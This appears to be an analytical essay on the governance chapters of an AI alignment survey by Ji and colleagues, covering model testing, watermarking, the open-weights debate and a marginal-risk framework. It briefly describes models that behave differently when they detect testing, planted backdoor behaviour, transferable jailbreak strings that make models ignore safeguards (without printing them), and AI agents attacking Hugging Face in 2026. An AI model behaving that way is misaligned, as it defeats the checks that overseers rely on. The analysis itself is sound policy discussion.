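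The survey's omission matters, but its chapter on tests comes directly before its chapter on rules, so readers reach each rule knowing how far they can trust the tests behind it. Maas's catalogue of instruments lacks this advantage. Maas set out to organise a very large literature rather than explain each topic in detail, so evaluations, audits, licences and liability appear side by side with little about how well any of them works. Evidence about tests also matters in court, where a judge deciding whether a developer was careless would want to know which tests it ran and what they could have found.

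Watermarking is a case where rules got ahead of the evidence. Watermarks are hidden signals that let a detector recognise AI-generated content. Reuel and colleagues point out that policymakers took up the idea while it was still unclear whether existing methods could do what they wanted. In 2018, Dafoe had asked the more general question of how far outsiders would be able to observe that an AI system was safe. The survey's chapter on assurance in effect answers this question at length, and the answer is rather discouraging.

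Ji and colleagues do offer some technical help for regulators. One example is a testing method by Zhu and colleagues (2023) that generates new problems each time, so a model cannot score well by memorising published test items. The method does not address a system that detects it is being tested and behaves differently.

### The case for and against releasing weights

Open models make most of these instruments harder to use. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run, change and share the model without a large training run. A regulator can still fine the developer, but a fine doesn't remove the copies.

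Ji and colleagues call a model open if anyone can get its architecture and weights, and can study, modify, develop and use it, a definition they take from a 2023 paper by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues. Their examples are Llama 2, Falcon and Vicuna. They give two main arguments for release. The first is that more people can test an open model, so faults may be found and fixed sooner, as Meta claimed when it released Llama 2. The second, for which they again cite Seger and colleagues, is that release spreads power that would otherwise stay with a few large laboratories.

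The arguments against release concern misuse, since people can fine-tune an open model for harmful purposes, such as producing convincing disinformation. The survey's most striking evidence is an experiment by Urbina and colleagues (2022), who inverted a drug-discovery model so that it proposed 40,000 toxic molecules. The experiment shows that a small change can make a useful system dangerous. But the researchers were working with their own model, so their result is weak evidence of how much publishing weights adds to the danger.

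The other argument is stronger. Zou and colleagues (2023) used two versions of Vicuna, whose weights they could examine, to develop strings of text that make a model ignore its safeguards. The same strings also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose weights were not public. Releasing one model's weights can therefore weaken the safeguards of other models, including closed ones.

Ji and colleagues call the debate over releasing models unsettled, but report a prevailing view that doing so did not pose significant risks at the time. They cite no source for this view. They leave open whether developers should release more advanced systems, but point to guidelines that recommend measuring how easily someone could fine-tune such a model for misuse, and releasing it gradually.

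### What does a release add?

The survey also gives part of a better test. Citing Shapiro and Siegel (2010) on disclosing security information, Ji and colleagues say that the effect of disclosure depends partly on whether attackers already have the knowledge, but they don't apply this idea to particular risks. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a method around it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow.

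*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the method in six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
3. Work out which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that releasing the weights adds to the risk.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Biological weapons show why the second step matters. Ji and colleagues mention Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make such weapons, as a sign of what small groups might do with AI. Maas lists the same group among several programmes that had serious problems even though some of the techniques were in the public literature. These programmes lacked practical know-how and good organisation. A model that only repeats published instructions would therefore add little to the risk, but one that could work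 out why an experiment had failed and explain how to fix it might add a great deal.

Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, disinformation and scams, and found that in most cases earlier studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. They judged it low in some cases, such as using models to find software vulnerabilities automatically, but found that for many threats there was too little evidence to tell. This is a more careful finding than that of Ji and colleagues, who report a belief that the risk was small.

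They are also more cautious about the benefits. Published weights let outsiders examine a model but do not guarantee that anyone will, and developers of open models often keep the training data private. But they note that users can sometimes fine-tune away the safeguards of closed models too, so releasing the weights makes less difference.

The method has gaps for alignment. It covers only intentional misuse, so it leaves out models that cause harm without anyone intending it. An assessor who treats the safety of closed models as a fixed baseline would also miss the effect that Zou and colleagues found, in which releasing an open model makes closed models less safe. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can pass the test while the total risk keeps growing. An assessor could address this by comparing each model with models from several years earlier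 as well as with its closest rivals.

### Open models in late 2026

Llama 2 no longer represents the models people can download. The best open models are Chinese and trail the leading closed ones by some months. A company that adopts one still gets two of the benefits that Kapoor and colleagues describe. It can customise the model and run it on its own machines without sending data to the developer.

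The company will find it harder to rule out a hidden fault, such as the planted behaviour in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment. Buyers of an open model can inspect its weights, which METR could not do with GPT-4 in 2023. But the three teams that found a planted objective in Anthropic's auditing experiment could also search the training data, which usually doesn't come with an open model, so the survey's argument about outside scrutiny only partly holds here.

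A model's country of origin and its openness are separate issues. A company that distrusts Chinese developers could switch to an American open model, but that wouldn't reduce misuse, because a criminal can fine-tune an American open model as easily as a Chinese one.

The survey's reassuring view of misuse has held up poorly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mostly on an internal OpenAI model, so the attack is evidence of how a closed developer can respond, not of what open models can do. OpenAI had the transcripts and message logs, and could give them to investigators and stop the agents. If someone ran agents of similar ability on downloaded weights and private machines, the model's developer would have no logs and no way to stop the agents.

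A marginal-risk assessment should count this loss of control as well as any new ability the model gives an attacker. It should also revisit the low rating for finding software vulnerabilities, which dates from early 2024, because Kapoor and colleagues expected such ratings to change as models and defences improved. Until someone has assessed a particular model this way, gradual release is safer, because a developer cannot take back the weights once they are published.

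### How readers have used the survey

The authors announced the survey online with a list of its four areas and asked readers for missing references. They gave examples of what assurance and learning from feedback involve, but none for governance. An early commenter liked the survey's range and its clear explanations of methods for supervising advanced AI. Neither this comment nor the other early response mentioned governance. Two comments are very little evidence, but they suggest that the survey's first readers were mainly interested in other parts of it.

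Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adopt the survey's vocabulary but change what it covers, defining backward alignment as ensuring a system's safety through governance. They object that backward alignment only inspects systems and doesn't correct them. The objection is a little unfair to Ji and colleagues, whose cycle uses the results of inspection to revise the requirements for the next round of training.

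Their alternative, "Active Backward Alignment", is an engineering process. Developers first build a reward model separate from the system it will guide. AI agents search this reward model for flaws, software groups the flaws so a human expert can review them efficiently, and the expert approves each repair after automated tests. Malomgré and Simoens let crowdsourced human testers help with the search, but give governments and independent auditors no role. They keep the word "governance" in the definition, but the work they describe is what Ji and colleagues would call assurance, followed by more training.
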